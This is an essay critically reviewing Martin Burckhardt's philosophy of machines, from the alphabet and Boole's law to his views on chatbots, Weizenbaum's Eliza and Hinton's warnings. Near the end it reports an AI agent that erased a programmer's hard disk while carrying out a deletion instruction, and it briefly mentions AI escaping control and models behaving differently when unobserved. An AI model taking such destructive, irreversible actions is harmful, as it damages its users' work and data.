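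The boldest part of his account of the Middle Ages concerns the Virgin Mary. He argues that a machine deceives nature, and that the dogma of the Immaculate Conception is therefore a perfect machine, which he calls a flying machine for pure reason. He finds the same pattern in Gutenberg's workshop, where a hard steel punch stamped a mould from which the printer could cast any number of clean letters. The headline of Dotzler's review, "Flights of Thought", is a fair description of this chapter. Burckhardt cites the old belief that Mary conceived Jesus through the ear, but the dogma is about Mary's own conception. Thomas Aquinas, the most famous scholastic, rejected the doctrine. Burckhardt also says that the Gothic cathedrals were all dedicated to Mary, but those of Bourges and Sens are dedicated to Saint Stephen.

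### The alphabet and the lost form

Burckhardt proposes an older pair of machines for the Greeks, the alphabet and lost-wax casting. To cast a bronze this way, a sculptor models the figure in wax and covers it with plaster, leaving channels. Heat hardens the plaster and melts the wax, which runs out. The founder then pours molten metal into the empty space.

Burckhardt is interested in that empty space. A sculptor has to struggle with stone, but with wax he can give metal any shape he can imagine. He can even make a god who will outlive him, which raises the awkward question of how people can believe in a god they made themselves. Burckhardt answers that the metalworkers attributed their skill to a higher power and forgot their own part in the work. In his theory, this forgetting is the origin of both the unconscious and metaphysics, the belief in an eternal order beyond nature.

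His account of the alphabet is similar. Once the letter A no longer looked like a bull, people could imagine that it had always existed. The Greeks used one word, *stoicheion*, for a letter and for an element of nature, and Burckhardt thinks they came to see the world as made of basic parts, as words are made of letters. The sophist Thrasymachus still had his name spelled letter by letter on his tombstone. In Burckhardt's reading, Plato had erased the memory of the alphabet's origin a generation later.

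Burckhardt says that lost-wax casting enabled the Cretans to make their metal Zeus around 1500 BC. But the technique was in use in the Levant more than two thousand years earlier, for copper objects found in a cave at Nahal Mishmar, near the Dead Sea, and metalworkers in the Indus valley used it in the third millennium BC. If the empty mould leads people to metaphysics, it is strange that this took so long and happened in Greece. He could reply that metaphysics required the alphabet as well as the mould. But he also claims that concepts such as identity, causality and logic make sense only with an alphabet, and the Mohists, a Chinese school of the fourth and third centuries BC, worked on logic in a non-alphabetic script.

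Preisker and Raskin raise a related objection to *Philosophie der Maschine*, that Burckhardt judges other ways of thinking by a Eurocentric idea of philosophy, science and logic. They also say he sets Europeans against non-Europeans and leaves out both the conflicts within Europe and the exchanges between cultures. This surprised them in a book that traces slavery and genocide to the violence of the machine's order. The alphabet is a good example of exchange between cultures, since the Greeks got it from the Phoenicians, as Burckhardt himself stresses.

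### Freud's gears and Leroi-Gourhan's hammer

Burckhardt disagrees with Freud about the unconscious as well as the history of the drives. Freud's unconscious belongs to the individual and has no concept of time or negation, while Burckhardt's includes clock time and exists between people, as money does. In *Blackbox Psychotope* he points to the psychiatrist Johann Christian Heinroth, who in 1818 wrote of an "Over-Us" that arches over the inner life of a community. Burckhardt says Freud privatised this idea by replacing it with the superego, whose German name means "Over-I". Burckhardt's unconscious also differs from Carl Gustav Jung's collective unconscious, which has timeless archetypes.

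He also argues that Freud forgot a machine of his own. In 1895 Freud was sketching the mind as an apparatus of nerves and energy, and in October he wrote to his friend Wilhelm Fliess that the gears fitted together and the thing would soon run by itself. The primal horde and Oedipus came later. Burckhardt says in the essay on desiring machines that Freud then gave his construction a basis in nature, so that nobody could see he had built it. The letter is good evidence of where Freud got his picture of the mind, though it offers little evidence about how the mind works.

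"Unconscious" may be too strong a word for what Burckhardt describes. He says that the thing repressed is a pattern as familiar as the air, not a childhood shock. In Freud's theory, repressed material meets resistance as it nears consciousness, which is how an analyst recognises it. But a pattern that is merely too familiar becomes visible as soon as someone points it out. Burckhardt met no such resistance when he discovered the bull in the letter A with a book in a car park.

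He also rejects the theory that tools extend human organs. He attributes it to the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, although the German philosopher Ernst Kapp had published a version in 1877. On this view, the hammer is a stronger fist, the book an external memory and the computer an external brain. Burckhardt objects that this makes every invention a copy of something nature had already supplied. It is also hard to say which organ interest on a loan would extend.

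This is a fair point, and his example of gears would have supported it even better, since no part of the human body turns on an axle. But the two theories are compatible, because a tool may begin as an aid to the hand or the memory and later lead to ideas that its makers never had in mind. Burckhardt says roughly this about the alphabet. He concludes by adapting President Kennedy's "ask not" line, telling his listeners to ask what the machine wants from them. Since machines of this kind want nothing, the useful question is what people have to become to live with them.

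### Boole's law and the digital copy

Burckhardt's strangest example of alien logic is x = xⁿ, the formula at the centre of *All and Nothing*, his book with Höfer. In Vienna he again interpreted it as a statement about copying, and called it a "threat of proliferation".

Boole, however, meant a rule about classes of things. In *The Laws of Thought* (1854) a letter stands for a class, and two letters side by side stand for the things that belong to both classes. If x is white things and y is sheep, then xy is white sheep. If both letters stand for white things, the result is still white things, so x·x = x. Boole's own example is that "good, good" men are simply good men.

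Boole looked for numbers that obey the law only after this, and arrived at 0 and 1. Burckhardt reverses the order, as though Boole had started by asking what zero and one have in common. The general exponent does come from Boole, but from an earlier book than the 1854 work Burckhardt cites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*, Boole wrote xⁿ = x in 1847 and replaced it with x² = x in 1854. The title *All and Nothing* is also faithful to Boole, who used 1 for the universe of things under discussion and 0 for nothing.

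Burckhardt uses Boole's law to describe a world filling up with copies, but under that law repetition adds nothing. A more natural way to write "this and another one" would be x + x, but Boole allowed addition only for classes with no members in common. A class shares all its members with itself, so x + x has no meaning in his system unless x is empty, and his algebra cannot represent a second copy.

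Burckhardt's reading is partly true. The thousandth copy of a file has the same content as the first, and Boole's law expresses that sameness rather well. It does not express how many copies there are or explain how exact copying works. A digital circuit copies exactly because it reads every signal as one of a few fixed values and restores it to that value, which removes small errors. Two values are convenient but not necessary. The Setun, a computer built in Moscow in 1958, used −1, 0 and 1 and could copy its data just as exactly, even though −1 breaks Boole's law, since −1 times −1 is 1. In her review *All and Nothing*, Ackerberg-Hastings (2018) observed that the book uses Boolean algebra mainly as people use it now and not in its historical context. It seems best to take the formula as an emblem that supports no conclusions about copying.

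### What could count against the theory?

Burckhardt's argument can be hard to refute because he treats even silence as evidence for it. He says the scholastics repress the machine when they do not mention it, glorify it when they call God a clockmaker, and unknowingly help it along when they preach against interest. He opens *Über dem Luftmeer* with Freud, who found meaning first in the silence after his lectures and later in the vigorous denials. The form of *Philosophie der Maschine*, a chain of 425 aphorisms, also makes it harder to say when Burckhardt is wrong. Preisker and Raskin liked the openness of this form, which they thought made the book a joint project of author and reader.

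In some cases the silence about a machine's origins has a simpler cause, or does not exist. In his essay on desiring machines, Burckhardt says that the alphabet, the wheelwork and the computer all have dark origins, and that each machine therefore hides its own past. The alphabet's origins are obscure mainly because so few early inscriptions survive. The computer's are well documented, since Charles Babbage's collected works came out in eleven volumes in 1989 and historians have written about him at length.

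Burckhardt's best answer is a comparison in *Blackbox Psychotope*. If the wheelwork shaped minds, societies it reached only slightly or not at all should have different habits. He says that early capitalism took root only in the part of Christendom that had Gothic cathedrals, universities and guilds. By his account, Greek Orthodox Christians were still debating in the eighteenth century whether printing profaned the word of God, and in Japan before the Meiji period began in 1868, punctuality could only be an empty phrase. He adds that people in Gothic Europe once made the same objections to the new order and then stopped, so religion or culture alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is a real argument because these cases could have contradicted his theory.

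Some cases do not fit Burckhardt's argument. Jesuits brought mechanical clocks to Japan in the sixteenth century. Japanese craftsmen adapted them to show hours that grew longer and shorter with the seasons, and people went on using such hours until 1873. Merchants in Osaka were trading rice futures by the 1730s, so an advanced money economy did not need equal hours either. In China, the official Su Song built a water-driven clock tower in Kaifeng in the late eleventh century, with gears and moving figures that announced the time. It had nearly everything Burckhardt looks for in a wheelwork automaton, and it predated the European ones.

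He might reply that a single tower does not create a psychotope, and that a machine has to enter everyday life before it can shape anybody. That is reasonable, but he would then have to explain why the machine spread in one place and remained a curiosity in another. The obvious explanations are towns, guilds and merchants, which Burckhardt wanted to derive from the machine.

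## What does he say about artificial intelligence?

Burckhardt has followed artificial intelligence since the 1980s, and he regards it as a late product of digitalisation rather than a new kind of machine. He thinks it strikes people as alien because they never came to terms with the computer, except as consumers who press buttons. His fullest statement is "The Man of the Crowd", a lecture that *Ex nihilo* published in English on 14 November 2025. He went further in *Claude, mon ami* ("Claude, My Friend"), an essay from late 2025 or early 2026 about writing software with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

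### The man of the crowd

Burckhardt took his title from an 1840 story by Edgar Allan Poe. The narrator sits in a London coffee house and sorts the passers-by into types until he notices an old man who fits none of them. He follows the man through the city for a night and a day, and learns only that the man goes wherever there are other people. In Burckhardt's reading, the man has lost his inner centre and is absorbed in whatever happens around him.

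Burckhardt says that people meet this man whenever they type into ChatGPT or ask an image generator for a picture. The result is "our stochastic self", a product of the statistical patterns in what people have already written and drawn. He calls it a "mediocre" version of ourselves, in the literal sense of middling, though he grants that it may look more intelligent than the essays of whole cohorts of undergraduates. He concludes that it has nothing to do with true intelligence and that even speaking of artificial intelligence is a kind of self-deception. *Post Mortem II*, an October 2025 note by Stanley and Burckhardt, proposes "Reflective Intelligence" instead.

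Poe's old man is an odd emblem for an average, because he is the one person in the street the narrator can't classify. The narrator eventually gives up and compares him to a book that does not permit itself to be read. The old man works better as a picture of something that has no position of its own and adapts to its company, like a chatbot that agrees with two opposite opinions in a row. Burckhardt also says, without giving evidence, that Poe wrote the story after reading a treatise by Babbage. He says Babbage's Analytical Engine put 10,000 French calculators out of work, but Babbage never finished building it.

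### Is a chatbot an average?

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge body of writing. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so "stochastic" is a fair description. "Average" is less accurate, because the probabilities depend on all the preceding text. The model will continue a careful proof differently from a quarrel on a forum. Developers also train their models on problems with checkable answers and strengthen whatever led to a correct one, which shifts the output from what people usually write towards what solves the problem.

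Some results were already hard to reconcile with the claim when Burckhardt made it. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had solved four problems, enough for a silver medal. One of those systems, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Olympiad sets new problems each year, so an average of what people had already written would not have contained the solutions.

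Such proofs probably do recombine patterns from older mathematics, as Burckhardt might answer, but so do most human proofs. He never defines the "true intelligence" that would set human proofs apart.

A weaker version of his claim, that a model tends towards the familiar unless something pulls it away, is fairly well supported. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a short story ten times, with no further instructions, will probably get the same few names, plots and turns of phrase. Models used as judges also tend to favour their own output, which fits the view of AI as a mirror.

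This contrast probably exists because a computer can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable test for a good story. Burckhardt's description therefore fits best in fields where right answers are hard to define. Cultural theory is one of these fields, so his own experience may have misled him about the others.

### Weizenbaum's secretary

Burckhardt's main evidence for self-deception is a story he heard from Joseph Weizenbaum on his American journey. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that Eliza, the program he was working on, was simple and mostly turned a user's sentences back into questions. If she typed that she felt bad, it asked whether she felt bad. Although Weizenbaum gave her little to do, he noticed that she was always typing, so intently that she did not hear him come in. One day he looked at her screen and saw that she was using Eliza as a psychotherapist. Burckhardt calls this transference,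 Freud's term for a patient directing feelings about someone else at the analyst.

Weizenbaum's own version, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), is shorter and somewhat different. The secretary had watched him work on the program for months. She began a conversation with it in his presence and, after a few exchanges, asked him to leave the room. He does not catch her at anything. Burckhardt also gets some details wrong. Weizenbaum wrote Eliza with his own programming system, SLIP, not in LISP, and the terminals of the time were generally typewriters without screens. Weizenbaum may have told the story differently twenty years later, or Burckhardt may have embellished it. The printed version suits Burckhardt's purpose better, because a person who wants privacy with a program has already begun to treat it as a confidant.

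Weizenbaum was alarmed by psychiatrists who took Eliza for the beginning of automated therapy, and he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even ones computers can do. Burckhardt keeps the psychological part of Weizenbaum's account but leaves out this argument.

The story also casts doubt on his remedy. He says in the lecture that the "demon" of AI loses its power the moment people become aware of what it is, but the secretary was already aware. Her case suggests that knowing how a program works does not stop people from confiding in it, and that the program's design may matter as much as its users' understanding of it.

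#### Geoffrey Hinton's warnings

Burckhardt applies the same diagnosis to experts. In the lecture, his example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to a superintelligence. Elsewhere he uses Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and has warned of an AI that escapes human control. In *Post Mortem II*, Stanley and Burckhardt call it an "embarrassment of thought" that a leading figure like Hinton conjures up a race towards the collapse of civilisation. They complain that the excitement makes people overlook the computer's eighteenth-century roots. In *Claude, mon ami*, Burckhardt says that Hinton has turned to "Doomstalk" through the same misdirected transference that Weizenbaum saw in his secretary.

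This fits what Burckhardt has said since 1990 about the religious tone of the debate. In Vienna, too, he said that the promises of AI seemed chiliastic in origin. The information systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann is also wary of prophets from the industry. In an interview with the Austrian magazine Profil, *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), she said that people credit Hinton and others like him with deeper insight because they have access to things nobody else can follow.

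But a psychological explanation of Hinton's warning cannot show that he is wrong. When his secretary credited Eliza with understanding, Weizenbaum could open the program and point out that there was none. Hinton's warning is about what future systems will be able to do, and the way to test it is to examine the systems. Burckhardt should have been interested in Hinton's argument that a digital model can run as thousands of identical copies, each of which learns something different and shares it with the rest, which no group of people can do. This is very close to the "threat of proliferation" that Burckhardt finds in Boole's formula, but he explained the warning psychologically instead of applying that concept.

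### Shame and resistance

Burckhardt attributes hostility to AI to wounded pride. Freud had listed three humiliations of humankind: Copernicus's removal of the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin's theory of evolution, and psychoanalysis itself. Burckhardt thinks the digital revolution is worse than any of these because it affects everyone, while they at first troubled only a small educated elite. He compares the result to what the philosopher Günther Anders called "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel before the perfection of the things they have made. Anders described an acquaintance who hid his hands behind his back at an exhibition of machines, ashamed of such clumsy tools. Burckhardt describes this shame as a split in the self, "I am, but I am not."

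It isn't obvious why a mediocre copy of ourselves should humiliate anyone. One answer, drawn from Burckhardt's old argument about mental work, is that people may be ashamed to find that a mediocre machine can do what they were proud of, which is plausible for a copywriter or a translator. But the lecture also contains evidence for a simpler motive. Some years after the students visited the broadcaster's old-fashioned studio, one of its sound engineers stopped Burckhardt in a corridor and asked whether someone like himself could find work in the private sector. The man seems to have been worried about his job at least as much as his self-image.

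Burckhardt cites the film industry as the next case. Computer-generated figures have replaced the small towns that directors once hired as extras, and AI can now clone voices and dub a film into another language with matching lip movements. He says he could deliver a dystopian tirade about this but won't, partly because he considers the change inevitable. In a conversation released shortly before his 2026 book, he described artificial intelligence and populism as forms of a "shared fate", and he expects political consequences as deep as those of the wheelwork automaton.

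"Inevitable" is too broad a word here. The technology may well be unstoppable, but people still negotiate the terms of its use. The American actors' union ended its 2023 strike with a contract requiring studios to get an actor's consent, and to pay, before using a digital replica. It is easy to overlook such agreements in a theory that spans centuries, but they determine who earns a living in the meantime.

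### The Company Machine

Burckhardt says he also withholds the tirade because he enjoys the tools. *Ex nihilo* began using AI-generated images around 2023, with DALL-E and Leonardo.ai. In June 2025 its makers spent a day trying to animate their pictures with Google's video generator Veo, and in *Imagination Unleashed* they described the experience as a foretaste of a "magic mirror".

Most of the pictures come from the Company Machine, their own program, which turns essays and transcribed conversations into visual metaphors. The first version ran from a command line, and perhaps two per cent of its code handled the exchange with OpenAI's models. Burckhardt, who had learned to program at about forty, later used Claude to give it a browser interface. He was astonished to get code in seconds that would have taken a professional at his games company two or three days, and he felt less like a coder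 than a manager with a staff of specialists.

Claude often started a new session with no memory of the last one and undid solutions that already worked. Burckhardt therefore had it document the results at the end of each session, so that he could bring it up to date at the next. He also had to keep insisting on simple solutions, reusable building blocks and small steps.

He connects the pictures with Walter Benjamin's "optical unconscious", the details a camera records that the photographer did not notice. He says the Company Machine brings out images hidden in the language of a text, often surprising its author. This explains generative AI better than the idea of the stochastic self does. The pictures are strange because the essays are, and a model given unusual material can return something far from the average.

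Burckhardt has also experimented with Claude as an interviewer that reads his texts and asks challenging questions. He devised several situations for these interviews. In one, the "proxy war", Claude imagines an absent third person who would be outraged, such as a professor who hears that the European university owes its existence partly to the dogma of the Immaculate Conception. Burckhardt found the resulting program so inventive that he wished the journalists who had interviewed him had been as clever. He denies that Claude is in any way human and describes the exchange as a conversation with himself, like a novelist talking to his characters. But he also says that he finds overlooked perspectives in it, which is more than he credits a mirror with in the lecture.

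In an earlier experiment, he and Philipp Burckhardt of Carnegie Mellon University built a "cyborg psychologist" from off-the-shelf AI products. According to the LessWrong announcement, *Cyborg Psychologist*, it was meant partly to show what AI can and cannot do. A commenter on Stanley's *Follow up posting on Cyborg Psychologist* found the results borderline incoherent and thought programmers could have built everything in the app before GPT.

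Burckhardt still has high hopes for art, and says he would settle for nothing less than what the Renaissance did for European culture. In his account, the Middle Ages valued signs by their closeness to God, so thought ranked above speech and speech above pictures. The Renaissance raised the status of pictures, and Leonardo called music the little sister of painting because music fades away. Now that AI can turn a sentence into a film, Burckhardt believes thought has regained its old rank. The idea is attractive, but the Renaissance also had patrons and workshops that trained apprentices for years, and he doesn't say what would replace them.

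### Accidents, sovereignty and regulation

Burckhardt acknowledges the dangers of the tools he uses. In *Claude, mon ami* he tells of an experienced programmer who worked himself into a frenzy with Claude, ran up higher costs than a hundred colleagues and was eventually overwhelmed by code he no longer understood. The work damaged a critical module, and the company lost customers. Another programmer, who was simulating security leaks, had instructed his AI agent to delete files in certain cases, and the agent erased the programmer's own hard disk.

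Burckhardt blames such accidents on users' "magical" relation to the AI, which grants their wishes so quickly that they hand over essential decisions to it. He does not think the AI has to be malevolent. Hayner's *Maschinendämmerung* (2025) similarly uses Burckhardt's word *Weltherrschaftsmaschine* ("machine for ruling the world") for today's form of the re-enchantment of the world. Burckhardt's warning is sound advice for programmers, but it does not answer those who fear AI, because most researchers who worry about catastrophic accidents do not assume malevolence either. One of their standard cases is an agent with enough access that carries out a badly chosen instruction.

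His sharpest political remark is about "digital sovereignty". In European politics the phrase usually means a state's or company's ability to control its own data and software instead of depending on foreign suppliers. Burckhardt associates it with Carl Schmitt, the jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the state of exception and who later joined the Nazi party. He objects to people who invoke digital sovereignty to limit free speech on the internet, and calls this confusion far more dangerous than anything we fear from AI. He names no law or politician and does not say which fears he means. Much of what governments do in the name of digital sovereignty, such as moving public records to European servers, has nothing to do with speech.

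He has also commented on regulation in passing. In Vienna he spoke of the "astonishing excesses" of German data protection. In a postscript to *Claude, mon ami*, he says that Extinction Rebellion activists have replaced the climate with Claude as the ultimate threat to humanity, and he calls their outrage Luddite. He also acknowledges AI's harmful social effects there, but leaves them for another text. Zion Lights, a former Extinction Rebellion spokeswoman who now campaigns for nuclear power, was a guest on *Ex nihilo* in March 2026, and the announcement described the demonising of technology as a luxury belief.

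Burckhardt has addressed job losses, excessive trust in AI, careless delegation and the religious character of hopes and fears about AI. Neither the lecture nor *Claude, mon ami* discusses the European Union's AI Act, licences for powerful models, liability or limits on computing power. He also does not consider how developers could test whether a model follows its instructions when nobody is watching, a question that transference cannot answer.
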